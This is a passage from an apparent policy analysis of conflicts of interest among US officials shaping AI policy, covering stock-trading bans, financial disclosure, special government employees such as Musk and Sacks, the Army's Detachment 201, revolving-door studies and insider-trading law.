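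This timing doesn't show that Trump chose the trades or that anyone used inside information. An account that makes about 50 trades a day will often buy shares shortly before good news by chance. To detect a pattern, someone would have to examine all the trades, including purchases before bad news. A ban would make that examination unnecessary. The White House supported the July bill, which did not cover the president. After Chuck Schumer, the Senate Democratic leader, criticised the trades in November, a White House spokeswoman said Democrats had voted against a bill that would have stopped members of Congress from profiting from inside information.

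Democrats are divided over whether to include the president in a stock-trading ban, according to Zeteo's *Will Democrats Exempt Trump From a Stock-Trading Ban*, because many assume Trump would veto such a law. The new House could adopt a rule for its own members on its first day in January without the president's signature, but the rule would not bind the executive branch, which makes most decisions about AI.

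### What a ban for AI officials would have to cover

A ban for AI officials could list companies by their dealings with the government, as the nuclear regulator does. The list would include any company that submits models for official testing, applies to export AI chips or sells AI systems to an agency. It would also need to include chip designers and cloud companies that rent out computing power, since a rule about AI models can change demand for chips and computing power. Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon would probably be on it. Their shares are popular, but most officials could replace them with a broad fund at little cost.

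**Private shares.** The list would have to name private companies as well as publicly traded ones. The Fed uses brokerage statements to check its officials, but these often don't show private shares. Companies keep registers of their shareholders, so an agency could ask each company on the list to check its register for the names of covered officials and their families.

**Funds.** A register would show a fund's name but not the people who had invested through it. Bloomberg's *Warsh Edges Closer to Divestment Promise Ahead of Swearing In* (2026) reports that Warsh sold stakes worth at least $100 million in investments whose underlying holdings he had not disclosed. An AI ban could likewise require officials to sell their stakes in any private fund whose manager won't confirm that it holds nothing on the list. The ban should also cover funds that specialise in AI or chips. Broad funds hold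 AI shares too, but banning them would leave officials few ordinary ways to save for retirement.

**Options and bets.** Anything whose value depends on a listed company should count as a holding in it, including options from a former employer. The Fed also tells staff with access to its confidential plans not to bet on its decisions, in prediction markets or elsewhere. An official who knows that a model has just failed a safety test could, without owning any shares, make money by betting on its release date.

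**Spouses.** The Fed's exception for shares from a spouse's job would be a large loophole in AI, where companies often pay staff partly in shares. Yet without it, many people married to AI engineers could not take these posts. A fairer rule would let the spouse keep the shares and bar the official from matters affecting that company, except in posts where this would exclude the official from most of the work.

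**Temporary advisers.** The nuclear ban leaves out most special government employees. A similar exclusion in an AI ban would have exempted David Sacks, who had more influence over AI policy than almost any permanent official. It would make more sense for an AI ban to cover anyone who advises on AI rules, tests or purchases, however few days a year they work.

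## Public disclosure of finances

Most officials who own AI shares are allowed to keep them, but senior ones must report them publicly. Disclosure is easier to introduce than a ban or a duty to sell, but it works only if other people read the reports in time and are able to act on them.

### What officials file

Senior executive-branch officials list their assets, income, debts and outside positions, and much of the same information for their spouses and dependent children. According to the Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 278e*, nominees file within five days of their nomination and other new officials within 30 days of starting work. Everyone files again by 15 May each year and within 30 days of leaving. An agency can extend a deadline by 45 days, and then possibly by another 45.

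With only annual reports, the public might not learn until May 2026 that an official bought shares in January 2025. The STOCK Act of 2012 therefore added a faster report for individual trades. Members of Congress and their senior staff must report a purchase or sale of shares worth more than $1,000 within 30 days of learning about it, and no later than 45 days after the trade, as the House Ethics Committee (2026) explains in its filing guide. The Office of Government Ethics' *OGE Form 278-T* sets the same deadlines for senior officials in the executive branch, and the Department of Energy's *Stop Trading on Congressional Knowledge (STOCK) Act Periodic Transaction Reporting Requirements* lists a $200 fee for missing them.

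In the House, the fee applies only once a report is more than 30 days late. The clerk then has 30 days to post it online. A trade could therefore go unpublished for 105 days (45 + 30 + 30) without the member owing a fee, although the report would still be late. Corporate directors and executives, by comparison, must report most trades in their own company's shares within two business days.

Reporting several trades late can lead to more than one $200 fee, but $200 is only 0.2% of a $100,000 purchase. The committee can waive the fee in extraordinary circumstances, and it publishes neither the waiver request nor its decision. Deliberately filing a false report can lead to a prison sentence.

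Members don't have to include mutual funds or exchange-traded funds in their trade reports, even funds that specialise in chipmakers, though larger transactions should appear in their annual report. A member who invests in a private fund has to list the fund but not the companies it owns, provided the fund has more than 100 investors, an independent manager and shares that were open to the public. A fund can count as open to the public even if it accepts only very rich investors. A member could therefore own part of an AI start-up through a private fund without ever naming the start-up.

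### How wide bands hide a gain

Filers report most values as ranges, such as $100,001 to $250,000 or $1,000,001 to $5 million. House members can tick "over $1,000,000" for any asset above that value that belongs only to a spouse or dependent child.

Kelly Loeffler, who heads the Small Business Administration, reported before taking office that she had between $1 million and $5 million in xAI as of 3 January 2025. xAI later merged with SpaceX, Elon Musk's rocket company, which sold shares to the public in June 2026. By that day, Loeffler's stake could have grown to anything from $7 million to $2.6 billion, an analyst at the data provider PitchBook told Reuters (Rozen, 2026).

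The top of the analyst's range is about 370 times the bottom, compared with five times for the reported band. Most of the uncertainty comes from the missing purchase date. Cabinet members don't have to say when they bought assets they owned before taking office, and xAI's valuation rose by more than 7,000% between its first funding round and January 2025.

The $2.6 billion figure seems to assume that the band showed what Loeffler paid and that she bought very early. If the band instead showed the stake's value in January 2025, the purchase date wouldn't matter. The sevenfold growth implied by the analyst's lower figure would then put the stake at $7 million to $35 million, which is much lower but still a wide range.

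Loeffler did not respond to Reuters's questions. Public records showed no financial relationship between her agency and xAI or SpaceX, so even an enormous gain wouldn't show that she had a conflict at work. The same problem arises when an official's job is closer to the company, as with Emil Michael's xAI stake.

### Lisa McClain's xAI report

Lisa McClain, a Michigan Republican, is one of her party's leaders in Congress as chair of the House Republican Conference. *Periodic Transaction Report* (McClain, 2026) shows that her husband bought between $100,001 and $250,000 of private xAI stock on 15 December 2025. She signed the report 23 days later, on 7 January, well within the deadline.

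On 22 December, a week after McClain's family bought xAI stock, the Pentagon announced that it would add xAI's Grok models to its internal AI platform. On 13 January, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said Grok would also run on classified networks. Shaw (2026) pointed out this timing in *GOP Leader’s Family Buys xAI Stock Days Before Pentagon Integration* and noted that McClain regularly met President Trump and cabinet officials. Shaw also wrote that there was no public evidence that she had received confidential information about the Pentagon's decisions.

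McClain said in a television interview that she could "100 percent" assure the public that the purchase was not based on inside information. She said the Pentagon doesn't release such information, and added that if they had known, they "would've bought a heck of a lot more", according to The Independent's *MAGA lawmaker says of course she didn’t insider trade*.

That last argument is weak, because someone with inside information might keep a purchase small to avoid attention, or might be unable to get more of a private company's stock. But the timing is also weak evidence against her. The Pentagon had already given xAI a contract in July, so any investor could have guessed that more work would follow. xAI also announced in January that it had raised $20 billion, which gave people another reason to want its shares. Private stock purchases often take weeks to arrange, so the family may have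 decided to buy well before 15 December.

Coincidences like this are also fairly common. Suppose the government makes four important announcements about an AI company each year. A purchase on a random day has about an 8% chance of falling in the week before one of them (4 × 7 ÷ 365). If members of Congress and their families made 50 such purchases, we would expect about four to look suspicious even if nobody knew about the announcements in advance.

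The report showed that the family had a stake in a military supplier, which voters could not otherwise have known. To find out whether anyone had advance knowledge, an investigator would need to know when the couple decided to buy, who offered them the shares, and whom McClain had spoken to, none of which a financial disclosure form covers.

### Do politicians beat the market?

Because one suspicious trade proves little, it helps to look for a pattern across thousands of trades. If politicians use inside information, the shares they buy should later beat the market, and the shares they sell should lag it.

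In *Abnormal Returns from the Common Stock Investments of the U.S. Senate*, Ziobrowski, Cheng and colleagues (2004) found that a portfolio copying senators' stock purchases from 1993 to 1998 beat the market by 0.85 percentage points a month, while one copying their sales lagged it by 0.12 points. The gap is roughly 12% a year, a better record than that of hedge funds or even corporate insiders.

Eggers and Hainmueller (2013), in *Capitol Losses*, argued that people had read far too much into the Senate study's 12% figure. The study calculated the gap in eight ways, and at most three of the results were statistically significant. The 12% came from giving the most weight to the largest portfolios and trades. With other weights, the estimate fell by about half and could easily have been due to chance. Four senators made nearly half of all the trades, so a few skilled or lucky investors could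 have produced the whole result. A later study by Ziobrowski and colleagues found that House members' purchases beat the market by 6% a year, but Eggers and Hainmueller pointed out that the shares those members sold had done just as well.

Eggers and Hainmueller collected data on 422 members of Congress who held or traded listed shares between 2004 and 2008, and on their 48,309 trades. The shares members bought did not significantly outperform the ones they sold. They also reconstructed what members actually owned, which earlier studies had not done. The average member trailed the market by about 2.8% a year (95% confidence interval 0.5% to 4.9%). Investing $100 like the average member at the start of 2004 would have left $69 at the end of 2008, compared with $80 in an index fund.

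This work was less precise because members reported their trades in value bands, not exact amounts. In their main test of trading skill, Eggers and Hainmueller valued each trade at the middle of its band and the very largest at $250,000. A more careful method of estimating the amounts gave similar results, but it could not recover the exact figures.

Research on the years after the STOCK Act mostly suggests that members of Congress don't beat the stock market. Belmont, Sacerdote and colleagues (2022) studied this in *Do senators and house members beat the stock market?*, using the faster trade reports that the Act requires. In an interview quoted in Dartmouth's *Bruce Sacerdote Quoted in NYTimes* (2022), Sacerdote said that on average members "don't do particularly well" and would be better off in index funds, though serious insider trading by some of them can't be ruled out.

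*Capital in the Capitol* (Chen and Sacerdote, 2026) covers every member of Congress and their immediate families from 2012 to 2023. On average, their portfolios did no better than the market, and sometimes did worse. Members tended to own what financial professionals recommended, and to trade when small investors on social media wanted to do the same. We would expect this pattern from people who read the financial news and had no special knowledge.

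### The exception for leaders

Average returns can hide a small group that does very well. Wei and Zhou (2025), in *"Captain Gains" on Capitol Hill*, compared members of Congress who became party leaders with similar members who did not. The two groups had similar stock returns before the promotions, but afterwards the leaders beat their peers by 47 percentage points a year.

Leaders can beat the market even when the average member trails it. Suppose 400 members own shares, 380 of them trail the market by 3 points, and the other 20 are leaders who outperform those 380 by 47 points. The leaders then beat the market by 44 points, but the average across all 400 members is still 0.65 points below the market. A study that gave each member equal weight would show nothing unusual.

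Even so, a gap as large as 47 points calls for caution. Wei and Zhou's *Political Power, Personal Portfolios, and Risks for Corporate Governance* (2025) uses data from the mid-1990s to 2021, but only 20 people in it traded both before and after becoming leaders, so a few very successful shares could account for much of the gap. Eggers and Hainmueller had looked at leaders separately and found that they also trailed the market, but their study included committee leaders and did not follow the same people before and after promotion.

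Wei and Zhou's case doesn't rest only on returns. They found that:

- leaders earned more when their own party controlled their chamber, while control of the White House mattered much less
- companies whose shares leaders sold were more likely to face investigations or hearings in the following months
- companies whose shares leaders bought went on to win more federal contracts, including more without competition
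- leaders did especially well with shares in their campaign donors and in companies from their home states.

The sales before investigations are the most suggestive of these, because the same people had shown no such foresight before they became leaders. The contracts are harder to interpret, because leaders may have helped the companies, known about the contracts in advance, or bought shares in growing companies that would have won more contracts anyway.

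Members have earned ordinary returns since the STOCK Act of 2012, but Eggers and Hainmueller found ordinary returns before the Act as well, so the Act may not be the cause. *Detecting Information Channels in Congressional Trading via Temporal Graph Learning* (2026) reviews evidence of some change, a study by Karadas and colleagues which found that members' trades became a poorer guide to news about the wider economy after the Act. It also cites Molk and Partnoy, who found in 2025 that members still made unusually high returns when they bet on prices to fall. Wei and Zhou, whose data include nine years under the Act, conclude that disclosure has not removed the leaders' advantage.

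Studies of members' investment returns also test for only one danger, trading on secret information. A member who holds Nvidia shares for ten years and never trades on a secret might still vote to loosen export controls because of those shares. These studies would miss that influence, because the member's returns on Nvidia would be no higher than those of anyone else who held it. The studies of bailout votes are therefore better evidence on whether holdings influence decisions.

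### Does disclosure change conduct?

*Disclosure by Politicians* (Djankov, La Porta and colleagues, 2010) is the broadest comparison, covering the rules for members of parliament in 175 countries. About two-thirds had some disclosure law, but fewer than a third let the public see the filings. Countries with public disclosure tended to have less corruption. This pattern did not appear where politicians reported only to parliament, which suggests that it matters who can read the filings.

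These are correlations, and rich democracies with a free press are more likely to have both public disclosure and honest government. The laws may have reduced corruption, or honest politicians may have been more willing to pass them. Much of any reduction may also have come from journalists reading the forms.

India has better data on candidates' wealth than most countries because candidates for parliament must declare their assets whether or not they win. Fisman, Schulz and Vig used these declarations in *The Private Returns to Public Office* (2014) to compare winners with runners-up who stood again at the next election. The winners' wealth grew 3 to 5 percentage points faster each year, and most of the difference came from those who became ministers. US forms are much less suited to such a test because losing candidates stop filing and the forms report values in broad bands, which would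 obscure growth of that size.

The Indian study shows that disclosure can reveal unusual gains from holding office, but also that politicians could still make those gains while the public could see their wealth growing. The comparison leaves out politicians who quit to avoid filing a second declaration, who might have had the most to hide.

### When disclosure makes advice worse

Disclosure can also backfire. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), volunteers estimated the value of the coins in a jar they saw only briefly and from a distance. Each got a suggestion from an adviser who had examined the jar closely.

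The researchers paid some advisers more when the estimator's guess was accurate, and others more when it was high. Advisers paid for accuracy suggested about $16 on average. Those paid for high guesses suggested about $20 when the estimator didn't know how they were paid, and about $24 when the estimator did. The estimators trusted the disclosed advice less, but they didn't lower their guesses enough to offset the extra bias, so disclosure left the estimators worse off and the advisers better off.

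Advisers may have exaggerated because they expected the estimators to discount what they said. They may also have felt freer to mislead someone who had been warned. In the earlier model of temptation, that freedom would lower the personal cost of acting wrongly (c), while disclosure raised the chance of detection (p). Using that model's figures, if disclosure doubled the chance of detection to 10% but removed the guilt, the expected cost would stay at $10,000.

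Later experiments found conditions in which disclosure does more good. In *Nothing to Declare* (2014), Sah and Loewenstein let advisers choose whether to have a conflict of interest. Advisers who would have to disclose the conflict were more likely to turn it down, and so gave better advice. In *The Burden of Disclosure* (2013), Sah, Loewenstein and Cain found that people who are told about a conflict may feel pressured to follow the advice because refusing looks like an accusation. The pressure was weaker when a third party disclosed the conflict or when people could decide in private.

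A White House adviser who discloses AI shares to colleagues is in much the same position as the advisers in the jar experiment. The colleagues may not know how far to discount the advice, and may find it awkward to do so in front of the adviser. It would probably be better for an ethics officer to tell them about the shares before they hear the advice. The experiment applies less well to an official who files a disclosure form and then issues an export licence, because the public can't discount a licence as they can advice and can only object to it, usually after it has been issued.

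*Nothing to Declare* gives more reason to expect disclosure to help when officials can still change what they own. An official who would be embarrassed to report buying shares in an AI supplier may decide not to buy them. The effect should be weaker for shares the official already owns, because keeping them takes no effort and selling may be expensive.

### What a useful report would need

Disclosure works best when the reader has the power to act on it. An ethics officer who sees that an official owns xAI stock can reassign a contract to another official the same day. A voter may have to wait two years for an election, and then has one vote to cast on everything the official has done. The House Ethics Committee's staff check whether members' reports are complete and consistent with the previous year's, which helps to catch omissions, but a member can have a serious conflict and still report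 it accurately.

Officials must also report a financial interest before they take part in a decision that could affect it. McClain signed her report 16 days after the Pentagon's first announcement about Grok. Nobody has reported that she had any part in that decision, but if she had, her report would have come too late for anyone to ask her to recuse herself. Stockbrokers could automatically report most trades to an ethics office within a day or two. Officials buying private shares could report the agreement to buy before the purchase is complete.

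The data must also be easy to use. House members can still file on paper, and researchers such as Peterson and Grose's team have spent years copying forms by hand. The STOCK Act originally required a searchable public database, but Congress dropped that requirement in 2013. *The Amendment of the Stock Act and the Prices of Stocks* found that the shares most popular with members of Congress beat the market around the time of that change. Investors may have expected those companies to benefit from weaker scrutiny, but most of them are large, well-known companies whose share prices move for many other reasons.

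The most useful change for AI holdings would be to ask for the purchase date, the number of shares and the price. With those details, anyone could have quickly calculated Loeffler's gain. A standard company identifier would let an agency check its officials' holdings against its list of suppliers every night, and would make a stake held under another name easier to find.

Officials could reasonably object that publishing exact figures would expose their families' finances in detail. The House Ethics Committee's guide says the forms "are not intended as net worth reports". Some good candidates might also refuse a post on these terms. The rules could require exact figures only for companies that sell AI to the government or need its permission to export, and keep the bands for everything else. Alternatively, officials could give the exact figures to an ethics officer and publish only the bands,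 though the public would then have to trust that the officer had read the figures.

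## Two posts at once and moves between them

An official who has sold every AI share may still work for an AI company, or hope to. A salary or a promised job is like owning shares, because it depends on the company doing well and staying on good terms with the official. The official can't sell a job prospect, so they have to give up one of the posts, stay out of decisions that affect the company, or wait before moving from one to the other.

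Suppose an official earns $200,000 a year and could earn $1 million a year at an AI company for three years after leaving. The move would be worth an extra $2.4 million before tax. A decision that raised her chance of getting an offer by five percentage points would be worth $120,000 to her. That is more than the shareholder with $1 million in stock stood to gain in the earlier model of temptation.

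The criminal conflict statute covers part of this problem because it treats the interests of an official's outside employer, or of a company she is negotiating to join, as her own. But an official who hopes for an offer and has not begun to negotiate has nothing to declare.

### The special government employee

Special government employees can work for the government and a company at the same time. According to *Special Government Employees*, an official ethics guide, Congress thought the government could not get the experts it needed if they had to give up their private careers for temporary service. Congress has therefore applied lighter rules to these 130-day appointments since 1962.

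A company can pay a special government employee for doing government work, but it generally can't pay a regular federal employee for it. Disclosure rules can also be lighter for special government employees. Lai and Lowenkron (2024) reported in *Trump names David Sacks as White House AI and crypto czar* that David Sacks's White House appointment did not require him to disclose his assets publicly.

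The lighter rules depend on the number of days, so the definition of a day matters. The Pentagon asked the Justice Department to count eight hours of work as one day, even if the person had spread them over several days. In a 2007 opinion, the Justice Department refused and kept the existing rule, which counts work on any part of a day as a full day. That opinion concerned a separate 60-day threshold, above which some restrictions tighten. According to a letter from Senator Warren's office, the Office of Government Ethics counts toward the 130-day limit any day on which the person is paid or does more than trivial work.

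Under the limit, an adviser who worked two days a week would use only 104 days a year and could stay for as long as the President wanted. It also doesn't restrict an adviser's influence, since one phone call can change a policy. The limit makes more sense for a scientist who reviews grant applications for two weeks each year than for someone who runs a national policy.

### Elon Musk's 2025 service

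Elon Musk served as a special government employee in the first months of President Trump's second term and led the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), an effort to cut federal spending and staff. He also kept his companies, including xAI, SpaceX and Tesla. He had a say in the budgets and staffing of agencies that were buying from these companies, regulating them or investigating them.

*Special Interests Over the Public Interest* (Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, June 2025) listed dozens of actions that the office considered questionable. According to the report, Musk's companies had faced at least $2.37 billion in potential liability from pending enforcement actions before Trump took office, and many of those actions had since stalled or ended. The Space Force had awarded SpaceX a launch contract worth up to $5.9 billion. DOGE had pushed agencies to use more AI, which could bring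 business to xAI.

The White House said in February that Musk would excuse himself if he came across a conflict. This left him to identify his own conflicts, in a job that involved almost every agency his companies dealt with.

Warren's office acknowledged that not every item on its list broke the law, though it argued that some may have. The list is also weak evidence that Musk's post caused these outcomes. SpaceX was already a leading launch company and might have won the contract anyway. Some items were only reported plans. For example, the State Department appeared to back away from a reported plan to buy $400 million of armoured Teslas after a public outcry. A better test would compare enforcement actions against Musk's companies with similar actions against other companies in the same months.

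The report also suggests that agencies may have been "seeking his favor". Recusal can't prevent this, because an official who fears for her agency's budget may treat Musk's companies kindly without his asking or even knowing. Only Musk leaving one of the posts would remove that pressure.

### The dispute over David Sacks's days

In September 2025, Warren and seven other lawmakers asked Sacks how many days he had worked. By their count, his 130th day would have been 29 May if he had worked every calendar day since the inauguration, or 25 July if he had worked every business day.

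The letter was dated the 167th business day of the administration. If he worked no weekends, Sacks could have worked almost four in every five of those days and stayed within the limit. But to stay within it for a full year, he would have had to average no more than about two and a half days a week.

David Sacks's investment firm, Craft Ventures, said he was splitting his weeks between Washington and Silicon Valley to stay under the limit on days in his government job. The White House said he counted the days he worked as AI and crypto czar. His spokesperson said he tracked his days carefully, according to The Shib Daily's *US Crypto Czar David Sacks Denies Exceeding Job Limit Amid Warren Probe*, which cited a CNBC report.

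A day of government work counts wherever it happens, so splitting the week between two cities doesn't show that Sacks stayed within the limit. Two days a week in Washington would have used 104 days in a year, and a substantial White House call from California every Thursday would have raised the total to 156. The lawmakers therefore asked about meetings and emails outside Washington, and about who at the White House was monitoring the total. The number was not public, so outsiders could not tell who was right.

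On 26 March 2026, Sacks said his time as a special government employee had ended and he was leaving his post as czar, Nandita Bose of Reuters reported. He became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, whose first members Trump had appointed the day before. The council's members also include Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta. But a senior White House adviser told Fox Business that Sacks would continue as czar while advising on a wider range of subjects (*Trump names David Sacks co-chair of tech advisory council*).

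Sacks seems to have kept much of his influence in what sounds like a smaller role, a seat on an advisory council. In a last-minute call in May, he persuaded Trump to scrap a planned executive order that would have put AI models through an extended government review, according to people quoted in Hindustan Times' *Inside the White House Tussle to Sway Trump on AI*. Trump later signed a slimmed-down version. Some officials had privately looked into Sacks's businesses to see whether he could profit from blocking regulation. His firm holds a stake in SpaceX, which now owns xAI.

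This account relies on unnamed people, some of whom may have been on the losing side of the argument. Sacks had always favoured light regulation, so he may have made the call out of sincere belief. The account also does not establish that he broke a rule. That would depend on his legal status at the time, the terms of any waiver and whether the order was narrow enough to be a particular matter. A private citizen may call the President to oppose a rule that would cost them money. The conflict statute binds people only when they act for the government, and it is hard to tell when an informal adviser is doing so.

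### Eric Schmidt and the national AI commission

Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, held a similar double role some years earlier. He chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 to advise it and the President. CNBC reported in 2022 that Schmidt and entities connected to him had made more than 50 investments in AI companies while he was chairman. CNBC found no indication that he had broken any ethics rule, and his spokesperson said he had complied fully.

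In its 2021 final report, the commission urged the government to raise its spending on non-military AI research to $32 billion a year. Advice this general would rarely count as a particular matter, so the criminal statute would not have required Schmidt to stay out of it. The advice could still have raised the value of a broad portfolio of AI companies.

Congress had wanted people from the industry, and other members came from Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle. Readers of the report knew who employed the commissioners and could allow for that, but not easily for new private investments they hadn't heard about. The commissioners could have addressed this by publishing their AI holdings and making no new AI investments until the commission had finished, which would have cost them much less than selling everything.

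### Detachment 201

On 13 June 2025 the US Army made four technology executives part-time lieutenant colonels in its reserve. They were Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the data company Palantir; Andrew Bosworth, Meta's chief technology officer; Kevin Weil, then OpenAI's chief product officer; and Bob McGrew, formerly of OpenAI and by then an adviser to the AI start-up Thinking Machines Lab. Their unit, Detachment 201, would advise senior leaders and work on "targeted projects", according to the U.S. Army's *Army Launches Detachment 201* (2025).

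*Tech Executives Commissioned as Senior Army Officers Won't Recuse Themselves* (2025), a Military.com report, said the four executives would not step back from their companies' business with the Pentagon. Steve Warren, an Army spokesperson, replied that they would not make purchasing decisions and that the Army had no interest in favouring a company. The next month, Defense One's *‘Innovation Corps’ tech execs are in training, but don’t have assignments yet* (2025) reported that an official could not yet say what the officers would work on or what conduct the Army expected of them.

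The Army has since described stricter safeguards. Its spokesperson Orlandon Howard told reporters for DefenseScoop's *Army commissions 3 more tech executives into Detachment 201* (2026) that members must:

- stay out of any matter that affects their financial interests
- file a confidential financial disclosure
- take ethics training every year
- have a lawyer review each task.

He added that the law bars them from choosing suppliers.

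Sankar reportedly holds Palantir stock and options worth more than $200 million, and the company has an $823 million Army contract for intelligence analysis, according to The Next Web's *More Big Tech executives just became Army officers*. Military.com estimated that a part-time officer of his rank earns about $10,000 a year. A 0.005% rise in Palantir's share price would be worth about as much to him. Sankar has pledged to give his Army pay to a soldiers' charity.

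If the Army applies its recusal rule strictly, the executives can't advise on much of what they know best. The Army's chief technology officer, Alex Miller, said in January 2026 that Sankar could not deal with any AI programme in his reserve role but had been very helpful on managing talent. This restriction is a safeguard, but it weakens the case for recruiting him, since many people outside Palantir know about managing talent.

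If the Army applies the rule more loosely, the officers' advice comes closer to their companies' business. The first four officers influenced work on munitions supply-chain data, investment in the Army's own factories, and strategies for autonomous systems and counter-drone technology, according to the U.S. Army's *Army commissions second cohort of tech executives into Executive Innovation Corps* (2026). Palantir sells data analysis, and Meta is working with the weapons maker Anduril on military equipment. The Army has not said which officer advised on which subject, so outsiders can't check whether any of them advised on something close to their own company's interests.

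Barring the officers from choosing suppliers only partly prevents them from favoring a company, because the Army decides what kind of system it wants before it invites bids. An adviser who persuades a general that the Army needs one large data platform instead of ten small ones has helped whichever company sells large platforms, without ever seeing a bid. The officers also take what they learn back to their companies. They may not disclose secrets, but no rule can make them forget what senior leaders generally want, and that knowledge is valuable to a supplier.

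In July 2025, Democracy Defenders Fund, a political action committee, asked the Pentagon's inspector general to investigate. In a letter reported by MeriTalk, it warned that the executives might use their positions or non-public information to benefit their employers. Most of the nearly two dozen officials, analysts and congressional aides who spoke to Military.com liked the idea of bringing technical talent into uniform but feared that any later contract with these companies would look like favouritism, even one won fairly.

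Others objected to the rank, which usually takes officers 15 to 20 years to reach. Shannon Szukala, a security analyst and Iraq veteran quoted in El País' *Destacamento 201, la unidad del Ejército de EE UU* (2026), argued that making the executives officers instead of technical advisers affected ethical integrity and public trust. Miller answered that units respond differently to someone in uniform. If he is right, the uniform also gives more weight to advice that suits the officer's company.

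In June 2026 the Army added three more members: Dane Knecht of the internet company Cloudflare, Sam Pullara of the investment firm Sutter Hill Ventures, and Serkan Piantino, who co-founded Facebook's AI research group. Pullara's case may be the hardest for a lawyer to review, because an investment firm can have interests in many companies.

### How the rules reach officers and enlisted personnel

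The U.S. Code classifies military personnel for conflict-of-interest purposes by their rank and type of service:

| Person | Status under the conflict statutes |
|---|---|
| Reserve officer on active duty only for training | Special government employee |
| Reserve officer who volunteers for more than 130 days of extended active duty | Regular officer |
| Reserve officer whom the military has called up involuntarily | Special government employee |
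| Enlisted member | Outside most of the provisions, including section 208 |

*Big Tech executives are joining a special Army unit* (Baker, 2026) reported that members of Detachment 201 must serve at least 112 hours a year and can work remotely. That is 14 eight-hour days. But if the Justice Department's way of counting applies to them, an officer who did the same work in one-hour video calls on separate days would use 112 days, well over the 60-day threshold.

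Section 208 does not cover enlisted personnel. A sergeant who tests a drone's targeting software while owning shares in its maker does not commit a crime under that section, even if her report decides whether the Army buys it, though a lieutenant who did the same could. The armed forces have to deal with the sergeant through their own regulations and discipline. The distinction may have seemed natural when officers made nearly all equipment decisions, but it fits less well when a junior operator may understand an AI system better than anyone above her.

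The Army is also recruiting more junior officers directly from technology companies. It used to commission fewer than 50 civilians a year directly, mostly doctors, lawyers and chaplains, according to Task & Purpose's *The Army hopes to lure civilian tech workers*. It now wants lieutenants and captains with a few years' experience in fields such as AI and robotics. They will be far less wealthy than Sankar, but many may expect to return to the industry, and a future job there could matter more to them than any shares they own.

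### Do future jobs make officials lenient?

In 2018, Haris Tabakovic and Thomas Wollmann studied US patent examiners, many of whom later work for the law firms that file patent applications. Each examiner makes many similar decisions, so the researchers could compare how the same examiner treated different firms. Examiners granted significantly more patents to the firms that later hired them.

The patent examiners were also more generous to other firms that might have hired them, especially in years when firms were recruiting. We would expect this from people looking for a job, and it is harder to explain if firms were simply hiring examiners who liked their work. Later patents cited the extra patents less often, which suggests they were worse. This is some of the best evidence that the prospect of a job can influence an official who owns no shares in any company.

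Like patent examiners, AI testers make technical judgements that few outsiders can check, and the companies they judge can pay them far more than the government does. But a patent examiner handles many routine applications with little publicity, while a government institute may test only a few major models a year, with several people working on each. Colleagues would therefore be more likely to notice a lenient tester than a lenient examiner.

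Future employers can also reward strictness. In a 2015 study, Ed deHaan, Simi Kedia and colleagues followed 336 lawyers at the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices US financial markets, through 284 cases of alleged accounting fraud. On average, lawyers who later joined private law firms had enforced the law more aggressively than those who didn't. A lawyer who wins hard cases shows a future employer how good she is, and clients will pay for someone who knows how the regulator pursues cases. But the researchers found some signs of leniency among lawyers based in Washington.

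David Lucca, Amit Seru and Francesco Trebbi reached a similar view of bank regulators in 2014, after tracing careers through a large collection of CVs. More people left regulatory agencies for private employers when enforcement was intense. If banks were hiring regulators to reward leniency, we would expect fewer moves at those times. The researchers thought it more likely that banks were paying for knowledge of the rules. This evidence is indirect because it covers job moves rather than individual regulators' decisions.

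The difference may depend on what the next employer wants. A law firm that files patents gains from a friendly examiner, while a firm that defends companies in court needs a skilled litigator. An AI developer might want either friendliness or skill. It could hire a government tester who had found a dangerous flaw in its model, because it needs people who can find flaws, or it could avoid anyone who had delayed a profitable release.

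If companies will pay more for experts in complicated rules, officials who hope to take those jobs have a reason to make the rules complicated. An AI testing regime that only the officials who wrote it understood would help their careers, but would probably be worse for everyone else than a simpler one that was just as strict.

### Cooling-off periods

A cooling-off period makes officials wait before they do certain work for a new employer. US law permanently bars former executive-branch employees from representing anyone else to the government on a specific contract, case or similar matter that they worked on. Many senior officials also may not lobby their old agency for a year after leaving. Both rules allow them to take a job at a company they regulated, as long as someone else handles the prohibited contacts with the government.

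A ban on taking the job would remove more of the temptation. In the example at the start of this section, if the official had to wait two of the three years, the move would be worth $800,000 instead of $2.4 million. Raising her chance of an offer by five percentage points would then be worth $40,000 instead of $120,000.

A long ban would also make recruitment harder. AI changes so fast that an engineer who spent two years away from it might lose much of her value to any employer, and she would know this before she joined the government. The government might have to pay her during the ban. It could also limit the ban to companies whose models she had tested, so that she could still work for their competitors. The patent study suggests that a narrow ban would only partly work, because examiners were generous to possible employers in general, not just to the one that eventually hired them.

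A rule that covers only moves to companies would miss some cases. Sriram Krishnan, who helped shape Trump's AI action plan, decided to leave the White House at the end of June 2026 to start an outside institution focused on AI policy (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). Whether such a move creates a conflict depends on who funds the institution. A cooling-off rule for AI could treat an organisation that gets most of its money from AI developers as if it were a developer.

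## Private use of inside information and of AI systems

People can profit from a powerful AI system without owning shares in its maker or hoping for a job there, so divestment alone would not prevent personal gain. An engineer who knows when her company will release a model could bet on the date, using inside information, which means important nonpublic facts learned through a position of trust. An official with access to a model that is closed to the public could gain from the system itself by asking it which shares to buy.

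### Trading in another company's shares

Suppose an engineer at an AI developer knows that the model her employer will release next week can do most of what an accounting-software company's products do. She bets that the software company's shares will fall, and they do.

US securities law bans fraud in general terms, and the courts have decided when insider trading counts as fraud. The National Law Review's *Insider Trading in Prediction Markets* explains the two theories they use. Under the classical theory, directors and employees may not trade their own company's shares on inside information, because they owe a duty to its shareholders. This theory doesn't cover the engineer, who owes no such duty to the software company's shareholders. Under the misappropriation theory, people commit fraud if they trade on confidential information in breach of a duty to its source, such as an employer.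 This theory probably covers her if she promised to keep release plans confidential.

The Supreme Court accepted the misappropriation theory in 1997, in the case of James O'Hagan, a lawyer who bought shares in the food company Pillsbury when he knew that his firm was advising a bidder for it. Unlike O'Hagan, the engineer knows only about her own employer's product and has to infer what it will do to another company's share price.

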